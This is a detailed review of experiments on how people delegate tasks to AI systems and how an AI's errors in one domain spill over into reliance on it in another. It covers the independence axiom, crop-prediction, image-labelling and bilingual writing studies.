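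Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose a rule for the spillover. Under this rule, a person follows her own judgement whenever she is confident. When she isn't, the probability that she follows the AI equals how often the AI agreed with her when she was confident. They base the rule on earlier findings that people's trust in an AI depends heavily on whether it contradicts them when they feel sure.

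Applied to the physician, treating common illnesses as the confident cases and each diagnosis as a yes-or-no question on which her errors and the AI's are unrelated, the rule gives these figures:

| | Balanced AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on common illnesses | 78% | 66% |
| Resulting reliance for rare illnesses | 78% | 66% |
| Team accuracy, rare illnesses | 75.6% | 79.8% |
| Mean team accuracy | 82.8% | 84.9% |

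Spillover cuts the complementary AI's lead over the balanced AI from 4 points to about 2. The balanced AI would catch up only if the complementary AI's accuracy on common illnesses fell to about 53%, barely better than chance.

The extra term in the formula multiplies the rate of disagreement in confident cases by the AI's advantage in the others. With rare illnesses, the physician therefore forgoes about 10 points with the complementary AI (34% of 30) and about 4 with the balanced AI (22% of 20). Each disagreement reduces her benefit more when the AI is better in her weak domain, because she forgoes a larger gain by ignoring it there.

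In a simulation with pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse, teams did slightly better with the complementary AI (70.0%) than with a standard one (69.1%). Alone, the complementary AI scored 61.0% and the standard AI 69.9%. The researchers estimated people's answers and confidence from a pilot study but used the rule itself to generate their reliance, so the result can't show that people follow the rule. The rule also excludes two of the possibilities in the earlier table. It assumes that people always trust themselves where they are confident, which rules out over-reliance there. It also assumes that disagreement can only lower their reliance where they are not confident, which rules out a contrast effect.

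### The axiom behind the name

Choice independence takes its name from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which goes back to work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. A lottery in this theory is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The axiom, in the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), is that for all lotteries P, Q and R and any λ greater than 0 and at most 1,

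P ≽ Q if and only if λP + (1 − λ)R ≽ λQ + (1 − λ)R

Here ≽ means that the person likes the first lottery at least as much as the second, and λP + (1 − λ)R is a lottery that gives P with probability λ and R otherwise. Suppose someone would rather win a trip to Rome than a trip to Paris. If a coin toss will decide whether she gets the trip she picks or a bicycle, she should still pick Rome, and the same is true if the other prize is a toaster.

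Von Neumann and Morgenstern left the independence axiom implicit in their mathematics, as Fishburn and Wakker (1995) recount in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit versions in 1950. But von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the main reason for accepting it. The two parts of a mixed lottery are mutually exclusive, so "no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". Complementarity here means that one thing is worth more in the presence of another, as a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one. A lottery that gives either a left shoe or a right shoe never gives a pair, so the value of one can't depend on the other.

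That reason doesn't carry over to delegation, because delegation doesn't involve a lottery between the two tasks. The physician has to diagnose both her flu patients and her epilepsy patients, and both results count. If she had to pay a monthly fee for the AI, it could make sense to drop it altogether once it became useless for one task, even if it was still good at the other.

A closer match is a condition from consumer theory that Fishburn and Wakker call conjoint independence, also known as strong separability. It applies to options with several components, such as a basket of goods. If two baskets contain the same amount of bread, a person's preference between them should not depend on what that amount is. For delegation, the components are tasks. Let q stand for how well task B gets done. Choice independence then requires that if a person prefers

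(AI does A, B done at level q) to (she does A, B done at level q)

for one value of q, she prefers it for every value. This concerns a single component, A, and Fishburn and Wakker consider separability of single components too weak to count as conjoint independence, which has its full force only with three or more components. The delegation version therefore demands less of people's preferences than the axiom whose name it borrows.

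The name does have a formal basis, though. Fishburn and Wakker show that conjoint independence has the same mathematical form as the sure-thing principle, a rule for choice under uncertainty, and that for lotteries with known probabilities the sure-thing principle is equivalent to the independence axiom. Erlei and colleagues also used a real lottery in their experiment, because they paid each participant for one official prediction drawn at random. If such a draw picks a single prediction on a single task, the outcome on the other task corresponds to R, and the original axiom applies quite directly.

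Beliefs are a more serious difficulty for the comparison. The axiom concerns preferences between lotteries whose probabilities are given, but a user has to estimate an AI's accuracy from what she has seen. Her estimate for one task may change with her experience of another, as Biswas and colleagues found in their 2026 experiment. Someone who obeyed the axiom could still stop delegating task A after seeing the AI fail at task B, if she believed the two abilities were related. If the tasks are in fact unrelated, she is wrong about the AI, but her preferences may be consistent.

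Erlei and colleagues argue that choosing between one's own prediction and an AI's is comparable to choosing between two gambles, but they acknowledge that people can influence their own performance, may know more about themselves than about the AI, and tend to be overconfident. They cite the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option to a menu makes a similar but better option more attractive, as an example of violating the independence axiom. However, the decoy effect concerns which options are available, whereas the axiom concerns what happens when the same lottery is mixed into two existing options. "Separability across tasks" would be a more exact name for what they tested.

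### The axiom's record with gambles

The best-known challenge to the axiom is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first is between these two options:

- $1 million for certain.
- A 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between these:

- An 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- A 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

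Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance on which both options pay the same amount, $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The remaining 11% of each option is the same in both choices, so the axiom requires people to take the $1 million option both times or the $5 million option both times. In an early experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, 17 of 29 participants showed the pattern Allais had predicted.

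Later evidence is more mixed. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present each lottery as a single list of probabilities instead of in stages. In some other conditions it tends to reverse.

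This record does not clearly predict how people will delegate to AI. The Allais choices test whether people are consistent when they know every probability, but a user who has watched an AI fail at one task must also work out how much, if at all, that failure should change their expectations for the next.

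## What happened when people could delegate two unrelated tasks to one AI?

Erlei and colleagues tested choice independence with two tasks that followed separate rules, so an AI's errors in one task did not indicate how accurate it would be in the other. They recruited 611 native English speakers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant played a farmer who had to predict how much water two invented crops would need, and could delegate either prediction to an AI. The researchers controlled how well the AI predicted each crop's needs.

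### Two crops and a hint

The crops were called Meemmaseed and Vussanut. In every round, participants saw the hours of sunshine (S, from 1 to 18), the average temperature in degrees Fahrenheit (T, from 32 to 108) and the wind speed in kilometres per hour (W, from 5 to 61). The water each crop needed, in thousands of gallons, was

Meemmaseed = 40 + 0.1·S + 0.9·W + ε

Vussanut = 40 + 0.15·S + 0.55·T − 0.3·W + ε

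where ε is random noise that neither the person nor the AI could predict. With 10 hours of sunshine, 70 degrees and a wind of 30, Meemmaseed needs 68 and Vussanut 71 before noise. Participants knew the baseline of 40 but had to work out the rest.

Meemmaseed was the easy crop because its needs depend almost entirely on wind. They rise by about 50 from the calmest day to the windiest, while sunshine always adds less than 2. Participants also got a hint that temperature didn't affect Meemmaseed and that wind mattered a lot. They got no hint for Vussanut, the hard crop, whose needs rise with temperature and fall with wind. The easy crop was therefore their strong domain and the hard crop their weak one.

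Participants first studied 20 past rounds for each crop in a table that listed the weather, the water needed, the AI's prediction and its error. A graph also showed the AI's errors for both crops. They then made 10 rounds of practice predictions, and after each round they saw the correct amounts beside their own predictions and the AI's. By the end of practice, they had seen the AI's predictions and the correct amounts for 30 rounds of each crop.

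In each of the ten paid rounds that followed, participants entered a prediction for both crops, then decided separately for each whether to replace their prediction with the AI's. They couldn't see the AI's predictions and received no feedback, so they had to rely on what they had learned earlier.

Each participant's bonus depended on one official prediction drawn at random. That prediction earned 35 coins, minus one for each unit of error, and 14 coins were worth £1. If the drawn prediction was for a hard crop and was off by 13, a typical human error, the participant earned 22 coins, or about £1.57. The participant would have earned about £2.32 with an error of 2.5, which was typical of the AI when it had the right formula.

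### Three AIs and two kinds of noise

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three AIs. The all-round AI used the correct formula for both crops, so its only errors came from the noise, and nobody could beat it in the long run. The substitute AI used the correct formula only for the easy crop, and the complementary AI used it only for the hard one. Both made systematic errors on the other crop.

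They also varied the noise, ε. Under constant noise, ε took a random value between −5 and 5 in every round. Under rare noise, it was zero in 80% of rounds and otherwise fell anywhere between −27 and 27. The average size of ε was almost the same under both, about 2.5.

The systematic errors also differed between the two noise conditions. Under constant noise, a flawed AI was off by an extra 24 units on the easy crop, or 30 on the hard one, in half of all rounds. Under rare noise, it was off by an extra 10 to 14 units on the easy crop, or 13 to 17 on the hard one, in every round. The extra error averaged 12 units on the easy crop and 15 on the hard one in both conditions.

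Three AIs and two kinds of noise made six conditions. The table gives the average errors in the paid rounds.

| AI and noise | Participants | Person, easy crop | AI, easy crop | Person, hard crop | AI, hard crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-round, constant | 102 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 12.0 | 2.5 |
| Substitute, constant | 103 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Complementary, constant | 100 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
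| All-round, rare | 101 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| Substitute, rare | 100 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 13.9 | 17.8 |
| Complementary, rare | 105 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 2.5 |

Participants predicted the easy crop better than the hard one, but even on the easy crop their errors were about three times as large as those of an AI with the right formula. The all-round AI predicted the easy crop more accurately than 95% of the people who had it under constant noise, and all of those who had it under rare noise. Nearly all of these people would have done best to delegate both crops. Most people with the substitute AI should have delegated only the easy crop, and most with the complementary AI only the hard one.

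If choice independence holds, people should delegate the easy crop equally often to the all-round and the substitute AI, which predict it equally well. For the same reason, they should delegate the hard crop equally often to the all-round and the complementary AI. The complementary AI is worse than the all-round AI on the easy crop but no better on the hard one, whereas in the earlier physician example it gained accuracy on rare illnesses in exchange for its errors on common ones. The experiment therefore measures spillover cleanly but doesn't test whether such an exchange is worthwhile.

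### How often people delegated

| AI | Easy crop, constant noise | Easy crop, rare noise | Hard crop, constant noise | Hard crop, rare noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-round | 46% | 52% | 78% | 71% |
| Substitute | 35% | 41% | about 37% | about 32% |
| Complementary | about 28% | about 20% | 73% | 82% |

Erlei and colleagues report separate rates for people who predicted better than the flawed AI and people who predicted worse. The approximate figures combine those rates.

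The substitute AI's errors on the hard crop reduced delegation of the easy crop by 11 points under both kinds of noise, even though it predicted the easy crop as well as the all-round AI did. Critics of choice independence would expect this spillover.

Complementary AI depends on the opposite effect, which is how errors on the easy crop change delegation of the hard one. Under constant noise, delegation of the hard crop fell from 78% to 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under rare noise, it rose from 71% to 82%. The AI's errors in the participants' strong domain had apparently made them more willing to use it in their weak one, which is a contrast effect. Erlei and colleagues say they did not expect this result.

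These spillovers were small compared with people's reactions to errors on the same crop. When the AI erred on the hard crop, delegation of that crop fell by about 40 points. People with the complementary AI clearly distinguished between the crops, delegating the hard one 45 to 62 points more often than the easy one. They violated choice independence, but they were far from basing every delegation decision on one overall rating of the AI.

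Ordinary reluctance also reduced delegation more than spillover did. With the all-round AI, participants kept about half of their easy-crop predictions for themselves, even though almost all of them predicted worse than the AI. The substitute AI's errors raised that share by 11 percentage points.

People were better at judging whether they or the AI predicted more accurately in their strong domain. With the complementary AI, 22% of participants were less accurate on the easy crop than the flawed AI, and they sensibly kept delegating 55% of those predictions. The rest delegated only 20% under constant noise and 10% under rare noise. On the hard crop, people who predicted worse than the substitute AI delegated about 55% of the time, well below the 71% to 78% delegated to the all-round AI. They would still have gained by delegating, but without a rule of their own they seem to have had trouble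 seeing how poor their predictions were.

### How firm the asymmetry is

Spillover reduced delegation to the substitute AI under both kinds of noise, while delegation to the complementary AI fell slightly under one and rose under the other. Averaged across the two noise conditions, easy-crop delegation to the substitute AI fell by 11 points (95% range roughly 4 to 18), and hard-crop delegation to the complementary AI rose by 3 points (95% range from a loss of 3 to a gain of 9). These ranges are calculated from the published test statistics. On average, the experiment shows no sign that errors in the strong domain seriously reduce reliance in the weak one.

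The difference between the two AIs is much less certain under constant noise alone. The complementary AI's 5-point loss there has a range from a 13-point loss to a 3-point gain, which includes the substitute AI's 11-point loss. Most of the evidence for a difference comes from the rare-noise conditions.

None of the individual comparisons provides overwhelming evidence. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The simple tests gave 0.034 and 0.038 for the two falls on the easy crop and 0.015 for the rise on the hard crop. But with four comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to nearly 20%, and a standard correction would leave none of these values below 0.05. Erlei and colleagues did correct for multiple tests in their main regressions,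 which also use each person's repeated choices. Those regressions confirm the fall under constant noise and the rise under rare noise, but they confirm the fall under rare noise only after allowing for participants' numeracy and attitude to risk.

Some of the asymmetry may come from the alternatives people had to the AI. On the easy crop they had a workable rule, and 40% of all participants had "a fair amount" or "a lot of" confidence in their predictions. On the hard crop only 13% did, and a quarter had no confidence at all. Someone put off the AI would therefore have a tolerable alternative on the easy crop, but only guesses she doesn't believe in on the hard one. If this explanation is right, people's weakness in a domain partly protects complementary AI there from spillover.

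The two AIs also differed in the size of their errors. The researchers made the systematic errors 3 units larger on the hard crop, because people predicted that crop less well and the flawed AI had to do worse than they did. People with the substitute AI therefore saw somewhat bigger mistakes, which may explain some of its greater loss.

### Trust in the AI and confidence in its predictions

After the paid rounds, participants rated the AI's overall reliability and trustworthiness. They also rated their confidence in its predictions for each crop and estimated its average error. Their general opinions of the AI did not always match their specific ones.

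Under rare noise, people with the complementary AI trusted it less overall than people with the all-round AI trusted theirs, and thought it less reliable. But they had more confidence in its hard-crop predictions and delegated that crop more often. Erlei and colleagues conclude that participants overrode their general feelings with a judgement about the task. A survey that asked only about trust would have wrongly suggested that people delegated less to the complementary AI in their weak domain.

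The substitute AI produced a different mismatch: under rare noise, its errors on the hard crop led people to use it less for the easy crop, even though they apparently knew it was good at that crop. Their confidence in its easy-crop predictions and their estimates of its accuracy did not change significantly, but delegation fell by 11 points. Under constant noise, both confidence and delegation fell.

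A person may violate choice independence because she draws the wrong conclusion about the AI's accuracy, or because she draws the right one and then chooses badly. In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) suggest that this difference matters because bad choices may improve with time, while a faulty way of forming beliefs makes learning harder. The crop experiment contains hints of both problems. But participants gave their opinions after making their choices, so they may have fitted some of those opinions to what they had already done. With about 100 people in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in their estimates.

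### Why delegation may have risen

One explanation is that the AI's speciality stood out more under rare noise. The complementary AI got the hard crop exactly right in about four rounds out of five, while its systematic error on the easy crop persisted. The difference was less obvious under constant noise, because the AI was slightly off on the hard crop in every round and predicted the easy crop just as well in half of them. Erlei and colleagues also link the rise to the large number of perfect predictions.

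Other research supports the idea that perfect predictions attract people. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found across nine studies with 4,820 participants that people chose between forecasting methods by how likely each seemed to give a near-perfect answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because under rare noise the all-round AI was exactly right on the hard crop just as often, and people delegated only 71% of those predictions to it. Its success on both crops may have made its work on the hard one less striking.

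The rise may also be partly due to an unusually low starting point. Delegation to the all-round AI was 71% under rare noise and 78% under constant noise, and the complementary AI's 82% would be a smaller rise from the higher figure. People with the all-round AI were more confident in their own hard-crop predictions under rare noise (2.42 on a five-point scale) than under constant noise (2.08), although their errors were larger. Erlei and colleagues suggest that so many noise-free rounds made people feel they had found a useful rule. That confidence would have reduced delegation to the all-round AI.

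The study also can't show whether the noise or the AI's errors caused the reversal, because the researchers ran only two of the four possible combinations. The flawed AI was always moderately wrong in every round for people who faced rare noise, and badly wrong half the time for people who faced constant noise. The researchers attribute the rise in one place to steady, moderate AI errors and in another to an environment that allows many perfect predictions, and their data fit both explanations.

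People might see a steady error as a fault confined to one crop, but take occasional large errors as a sign that the AI could fail on any crop. However, the substitute AI's steady errors on the hard crop still reduced delegation of the easy crop by 11 points, so steadiness alone doesn't prevent a negative spillover.

### From the farm to other work

Erlei and colleagues created expertise in a few minutes by giving participants a hint and an easier formula. A physician has years of practice in her strong domain and probably a better idea of where it ends. She might be better at keeping the AI's errors in one domain from affecting how she judges it in another. Or she might hold its mistakes on familiar illnesses against it more than participants did its mistakes about an imaginary plant. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because the same kind of people did both tasks and nobody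 was a real expert in either.

The two tasks were also very similar. Both asked for a quantity of water based on the same three numbers, so some participants may have judged how good the AI was at predicting irrigation in general. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) reports that people's trust in a robot carried over more strongly between similar tasks, so less similar tasks might produce less spillover than the two crops did. In the same experiments, people who saw a robot succeed at a difficult task trusted it with simpler ones, but seeing it succeed at a simple task did not lead them to trust it with difficult ones. An AI that predicts the hard crop well and fails on the easy one goes against the expectation that success at hard tasks carries over to easy ones, which may be another reason people noticed its profile.

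Participants made both predictions and both delegation decisions in the same round. Seeing the crops side by side makes it easy to compare the AI's work on them, which may encourage contrast effects. In ordinary use, the tasks may be hours apart, as when someone asks an assistant about a contract in the morning and a rash in the evening. When Biswas and colleagues later gave people dissimilar tasks one after another, expectations still carried over.

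Participants got no feedback in the paid rounds, so their delegation reflected an opinion formed during training. The experiment can't show whether people would have corrected a mistaken opinion after losing money on it, or whether the contrast effect would have lasted. But participants did have an unusually clear record of the AI's performance. Biswas and colleagues (2025) point out that the AI's errors were easy to measure and compare across the two tasks. Few people who use an AI at work have a table of its last 20 answers with the error beside each one. Spillover appeared even with such a record, which suggests that a lack of information was not its only cause.

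The flawed AIs also made large errors. An AI that misses by 24 units in half its predictions might never reach the market, and Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that smaller errors may not cause spillover. They also note that the systematic error they call "rare" wasn't especially rare.

In 2025, Biswas and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the experiment, summarised it as showing that an error in one task reduces delegation in the other. This fits the substitute AI but not the complementary one, for which they did not mention that delegation rose. In a separate study, *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) did find a negative spillover from the strong domain to the weak one. An AI's mistakes on familiar items made people rely on it less for unfamiliar ones.

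## Do the findings hold for other tasks and for language models?

Pareek and colleagues found that an AI's errors in the user's strong domain reduced reliance on it in the weak one, whereas Erlei and colleagues had earlier found no clear reduction. Later experiments with advertisements, grammar, travel plans and questions about pictures found that people carry impressions of an AI from one task to the next, although some of that evidence is weaker than it first appears. One important difference between the experiments is how much people could see of the AI's record in the domain where they had to decide whether to rely on it.

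### Unfamiliar images, with and without feedback

In an experiment by Pareek and colleagues, 300 participants each saw 30 images and judged whether an AI had named each one correctly. Half saw shapes, including ordinary ones such as circles and invented ones with names like "Pyrangle". The other half saw animals, including common ones such as cats and obscure ones such as the markhor. Familiar and unfamiliar images alternated. Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been correct.

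Participants correctly judged whether the AI's labels were right for 99.7% of familiar shapes and 90.4% of familiar animals. For unfamiliar images of either kind, they were correct about half the time, no better than guessing. They could therefore spot nearly every mistake the AI made in their strong domain but couldn't tell when it was wrong in their weak one.

The researchers scripted the AI to be 80% accurate for the first ten images, 20% accurate for the next ten and 80% accurate again for the last ten. Participants were more likely to accept its label for an unfamiliar image if it had just labelled a familiar one correctly. The odds of acceptance were 1.62 times as high for shapes and 1.56 times as high for animals. Someone who accepts 50% of labels after a mistake on a familiar image would accept about 62% for shapes and 61% for animals after a correct answer. Most participants also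 said they used the familiar images as a guide to the unfamiliar ones. One participant lost trust when the AI "wrongly identified something as easy as a cow".

Some of the published statistics are inconsistent. For animals, the reported coefficient of 0.576 implies odds 1.78 times as high, but the published figure is 1.56. The standard errors also look too small for 2,250 yes-or-no answers per task, though the effect would still be clear with more plausible errors.

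The design may have made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. In the example that Pareek and colleagues print, the AI's message uses the word "certain" when identifying the animal as a kakapo. If its messages were worded just as confidently when it called a rectangle a circle, participants learned to discount that confidence. They could also reject a label easily, because they received a flat $4 and didn't have to name the image themselves, whereas someone who rejected the AI's prediction for a crop had to rely on her own guess and might lose money on it.

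Average trust in the AI fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the inaccurate phase. Before accuracy recovered, some participants read a message from the AI. A message about an update to its model raised final trust the most, to about 0.7 points above that of people who got no message, while a denial of responsibility didn't help. Participants rated their trust in the AI as a whole, so the ratings don't show how much they went back to relying on it for unfamiliar images.

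Pareek and colleagues modelled their shapes on those in *You Complete Me* (Zhang, Lee and Carter, 2022). In that study, participants guessed a shape's category, saw the AI's guess and made a final decision. A feedback screen then showed whether their decision and the AI's guess were correct.

With this feedback, participants could tell where the AI was an expert and where it wasn't. According to Zhang's summary of the project, *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, they relied on the AI more as its expertise became more complementary, and their performance improved. A perfectly complementary assistant is right about the shapes its user doesn't know and wrong about the ones the user does. If these errors had put people off the assistant altogether, their reliance should not have risen.

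This is good evidence that people can distinguish between areas of expertise, at least within one task, but it doesn't measure spillover directly. The more complementary assistant was better where participants needed help, which would raise reliance even if spillover offset some of the increase. Stated trust did not always rise with reliance, which was also true in the crop experiment. In a second study, people agreed with the AI more when its explanations were worded to endorse its answer, and less when they were worded to distance the AI from it.

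### One assistant in two languages

Experiments with shapes and crops can be tightly controlled, but people rarely ask an AI about either. Biswas and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary task. They asked bilingual people in writing-related professions to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. Sixteen wrote the English one first and sixteen the Spanish one. All of them had a writing assistant based on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model and could earn a bonus for persuasive work.

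The model followed instructions better in English than in Spanish, scoring 75% and 43% on the first request in a test, although it paraphrased about equally well in both. The assistant could draft new text on request, rewrite a passage in one of six persuasive styles or continue a sentence by a few words. Biswas and colleagues focused on the drafting tool, which writers used most.

Writers who started in English used the drafting tool 28 times for their English advertisements, while those who had already worked in Spanish used it 10 times. This 64% fall amounts to about one fewer use per writer (0.63 rather than 1.75). The published test statistic (t = 2.2, p = 0.04) implies a 95% range from about 0.1 to 2.2 fewer uses per writer, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. A few heavy users could also have a big influence on a total of 28.

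Simple fatigue or boredom with a new tool can't explain why the group that wrote its English advertisement second used the drafting tool less for English than the group that wrote it first. If it could, writers should also have used the tool less for Spanish when Spanish came second, but they used it more (p = 0.017).

These results could be due to a chance difference between the groups, though. The writers who started in English used the drafting tool more in both languages, and with 16 people in each group, theirs could easily have included more people who liked drafting with AI. The advertisements provide some evidence against this explanation. If the English-first group had liked AI more in general, its advertisements should have been closer to the AI's text in both languages. Its English advertisements were 14.7% more similar to the AI's text than the other group's, but the Spanish ones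 differed by only 1%.

Habit is a third possibility. Someone who begins in Spanish, finds the assistant's drafts poor and writes the text herself may keep doing so when she switches to English, without forming any opinion of the assistant's English. That would still violate choice independence, since her use of the tool in English would depend on its performance in Spanish. But correcting her beliefs about the AI might not change what she does. A group that wrote two English advertisements in a row would help separate these explanations.

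The experiment also includes both complementary and substitute AI, as the crop experiment did. An assistant that works better in English is complementary for a native Spanish speaker, and any spillover from its Spanish to its English runs from her strong domain to her weak one. For a native English speaker, the same assistant is a substitute, and the spillover runs the other way. Each group had eight native speakers of each language, but the published comparison pools them. The fall from 28 uses to 10 therefore shows spillover from the AI's worse language to its better one, but not whether it affects the people complementary AI is meant to help.

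In a second experiment, 720 people read a text about the charity and decided how much of £1.50 to donate. English advertisements raised about the same amount whether their writers had started in English or Spanish. But the texts made little difference to donations in general. Advertisements written entirely by the AI raised about as much as the charity's own mission statement. The result therefore doesn't show that using the assistant less was harmless. A task in which better writing earned more would have been a fairer test.

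Biswas and colleagues suggest that their result may be a lower limit, since Spanish is one of the languages that AI handles best. A language with worse output might discourage writers more. But they acknowledge that it might also make the difference between the languages so obvious that writers judge them separately. They also wonder whether people generalise more readily between related languages, for example from Spanish to English rather than from Chinese to English.

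### What people expect when they start a new task

In their next experiment, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked people how accurate they thought the AI was. The writing study had not asked this while participants were working. The 240 participants each completed ten trials of three tasks, in random order. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a one-day trip and answered questions about pictures. In each trial, they either answered themselves or delegated to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, whether or not they had delegated.

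The experiment was about general-purpose assistants, but the AI's answers came from a script, not a language model. The AI got 30% of the grammar judgements right, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. The grammar score is strange because each sentence was either correct or incorrect, so random guessing would score about 50%.

Before each task and after every trial, participants estimated how likely the AI was to get the next answer right. Someone whose estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher than another person's tended to start the next task with an estimate 3 points higher. In a simpler regression, the difference was 4.3 points. If people had thought the AI was equally accurate on every task, the whole 10 points would have carried over.

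Even 3 points may overstate the carry-over, because some people are more optimistic about AI than others. An optimist will give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next, whatever happened in between. Starting estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point of general trust in automation on a five-point scale. Biswas and colleagues found that knowledge of AI and enjoyment of thinking couldn't explain the carry-over, but they left general trust out of this check.

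Another of their analyses compares each participant only with herself, which removes all such stable differences. The carry-over then falls from 3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.4 is probably too low, because each person changed task only twice and her estimate at the end of the second task depended partly on her estimate at its start. That combination lowers the result of this kind of comparison.

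The random task order gives a better test because it determined which AI performance each person had already seen. Each extra point of actual accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting estimate by 0.088 points, so people started about 5 points higher after a task in which the AI was right 90% of the time than after one in which it was right 30% of the time (95% range roughly 3 to 8). Optimism can't explain this difference, because optimists were as likely as anyone else to get the accurate task first. But each task always had the same AI accuracy, so the difference could still reflect something else about picture questions and grammar.

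People carry expectations from one task to another, but in this test a difference of 60 points shrank to about 5. These numbers are consistent with people keeping a small part of their last impression and mostly starting again. Biswas and colleagues interpret the result more strongly, as a sign that people form one global impression of the AI.

Wrong expectations may take time to correct. To measure this, the researchers compared people's changes of mind with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In their version, the correct change after trial t is

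(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief that Bayes' rule would give before the trial and n₀ is the number of past answers that the person's starting belief is worth. They worked out n₀ by asking people beforehand how one right or one wrong answer would change their minds. Suppose someone starts at 60% and treats that belief as worth nine answers. If the AI gets its first answer right, she should move up by 0.4/10, or 4 points. Participants moved about half as far as the rule required. An expectation that someone brings from another task will therefore last longer than it should, even when she sees the correct answer every time.

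### From belief to delegation

The 2026 experiment measured how much beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over between tasks, but it did not compare delegation after an accurate task with delegation after an inaccurate one. People delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate, so the effect on delegation can be roughly estimated. If that relationship is causal, believing the AI to be 5 points more accurate would raise delegation by only about 2 percentage points for someone who delegates half the time. In the crop experiment, the substitute AI's errors reduced delegation to it by 11 points.

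Higher self-confidence also went with less delegation, and the relationship became stronger when Biswas and colleagues held beliefs about the AI constant. For someone who delegates half the time, 10 points more self-confidence lowers delegation by about 4 percentage points, and 10 points more belief in the AI raises it by about 5. The first trial of a task was the only one where the effect of confidence was too uncertain to detect. These results match the paper's abstract but contradict its introduction, which says that self-confidence no longer predicted delegation once they took beliefs about the AI into account.

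This supports one explanation of the crop results, that people's low confidence in their weak domain partly protects complementary AI from spillover there.

Participants also delegated differently from task to task, rather than applying one rule to everything the AI did. At the same stated belief about the AI, the odds of delegating were about 2.2 times as high for a travel plan as for a grammar judgement, and about 3.2 times as high for a picture question. The tasks differed in difficulty as well as in the AI's accuracy, so these differences are not purely a response to the AI's record.

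### Does seeing the AI's record explain the difference?

The table compares the experiments. The last two did not measure people's strong and weak domains, so the table lists their tasks instead.

| Experiment | Spillover from | Spillover to | What people had seen of the AI's record there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlei and colleagues, complementary AI | Strong domain | Weak domain | 30 rounds | Errors changed delegation by −5 points (not significant) or +11 points |
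| Erlei and colleagues, substitute AI | Weak domain | Strong domain | 30 rounds | Errors lowered delegation by 11 points |
| Pareek and colleagues | Strong domain | Weak domain | Nothing they could check | Errors lowered agreement, by about 12 points from a level near 60% |
| Biswas and colleagues (2025) | Spanish | English | A short tutorial | 64% fewer uses of the drafting tool |
| Biswas and colleagues (2026) | Previous task | Next task | Nothing yet | Belief about 5 points higher after a task with 60 points more accuracy |

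The results are consistent with the idea that a visible record of the AI's performance protects people from spillover from their strong domain to their weak one. Participants in the crop experiment had watched the complementary AI succeed in their weak domain, and its errors elsewhere did little harm. Participants who looked at unfamiliar animals had no such evidence, so they relied on what they had seen in their strong domain. A contrast effect was hardly possible for them, because they could not see that the AI had a speciality.

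The experiments with shapes point the same way. Zhang, Lee and Carter's participants received feedback and worked out where the AI was an expert, while Pareek and colleagues' participants received none and judged the AI by its last familiar answer. This comparison is the closest published work comes to a direct test, but the two experiments also differed in what they measured and in how the AI's accuracy changed. A proper test would give only some people feedback in their weak domain and keep everything else the same.

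People saw the substitute AI's good predictions for the easy crop and still delegated that crop to it less, so a visible record is not enough to keep people relying on an AI. But they had a workable rule of their own for that crop. A visible record may therefore sustain reliance mainly where people have no good alternative. People lack a good alternative in their weak domain almost by definition, but that alone did not keep them relying on the AI that labelled unfamiliar animals. Sustained reliance may require both a visible record and the lack of a good alternative, but no experiment has varied the two separately.

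If this explanation is right, the contrast effect will be less common outside the laboratory than the crop experiment suggests. People are bad at checking answers in their weak domain, which is often why they want help there. A general practitioner may wait months to learn whether an AI was right about a rare disease, and until then, much like someone looking at a markhor, she can't tell. Where results arrive quickly, as when a program runs or crashes, even a beginner can see how well the AI does.

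People who avoid an AI may also miss evidence of how well it performs. In the crop experiment and the 2026 experiment, people saw the AI's answers whether or not they wanted them. But a writer who has given up on the drafting tool never sees the good English drafts that might change her mind. Fewer people tried the tool in English after working in Spanish, although a second tutorial had encouraged them to test it. So in ordinary use, a small initial spillover could last.

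There is little direct evidence on language models. Only the advertisement study used a working one, with 32 writers and a model far behind today's assistants. A current model may write Spanish and English about equally well, so users would have little to generalise from. It will also make fewer obvious mistakes on easy tasks, the kind that Pareek and colleagues used to lower trust. But a chatbot explains its answers fluently whether they are right or wrong, so users may find it even harder to judge the limits of its skill, though none of these experiments tested this.

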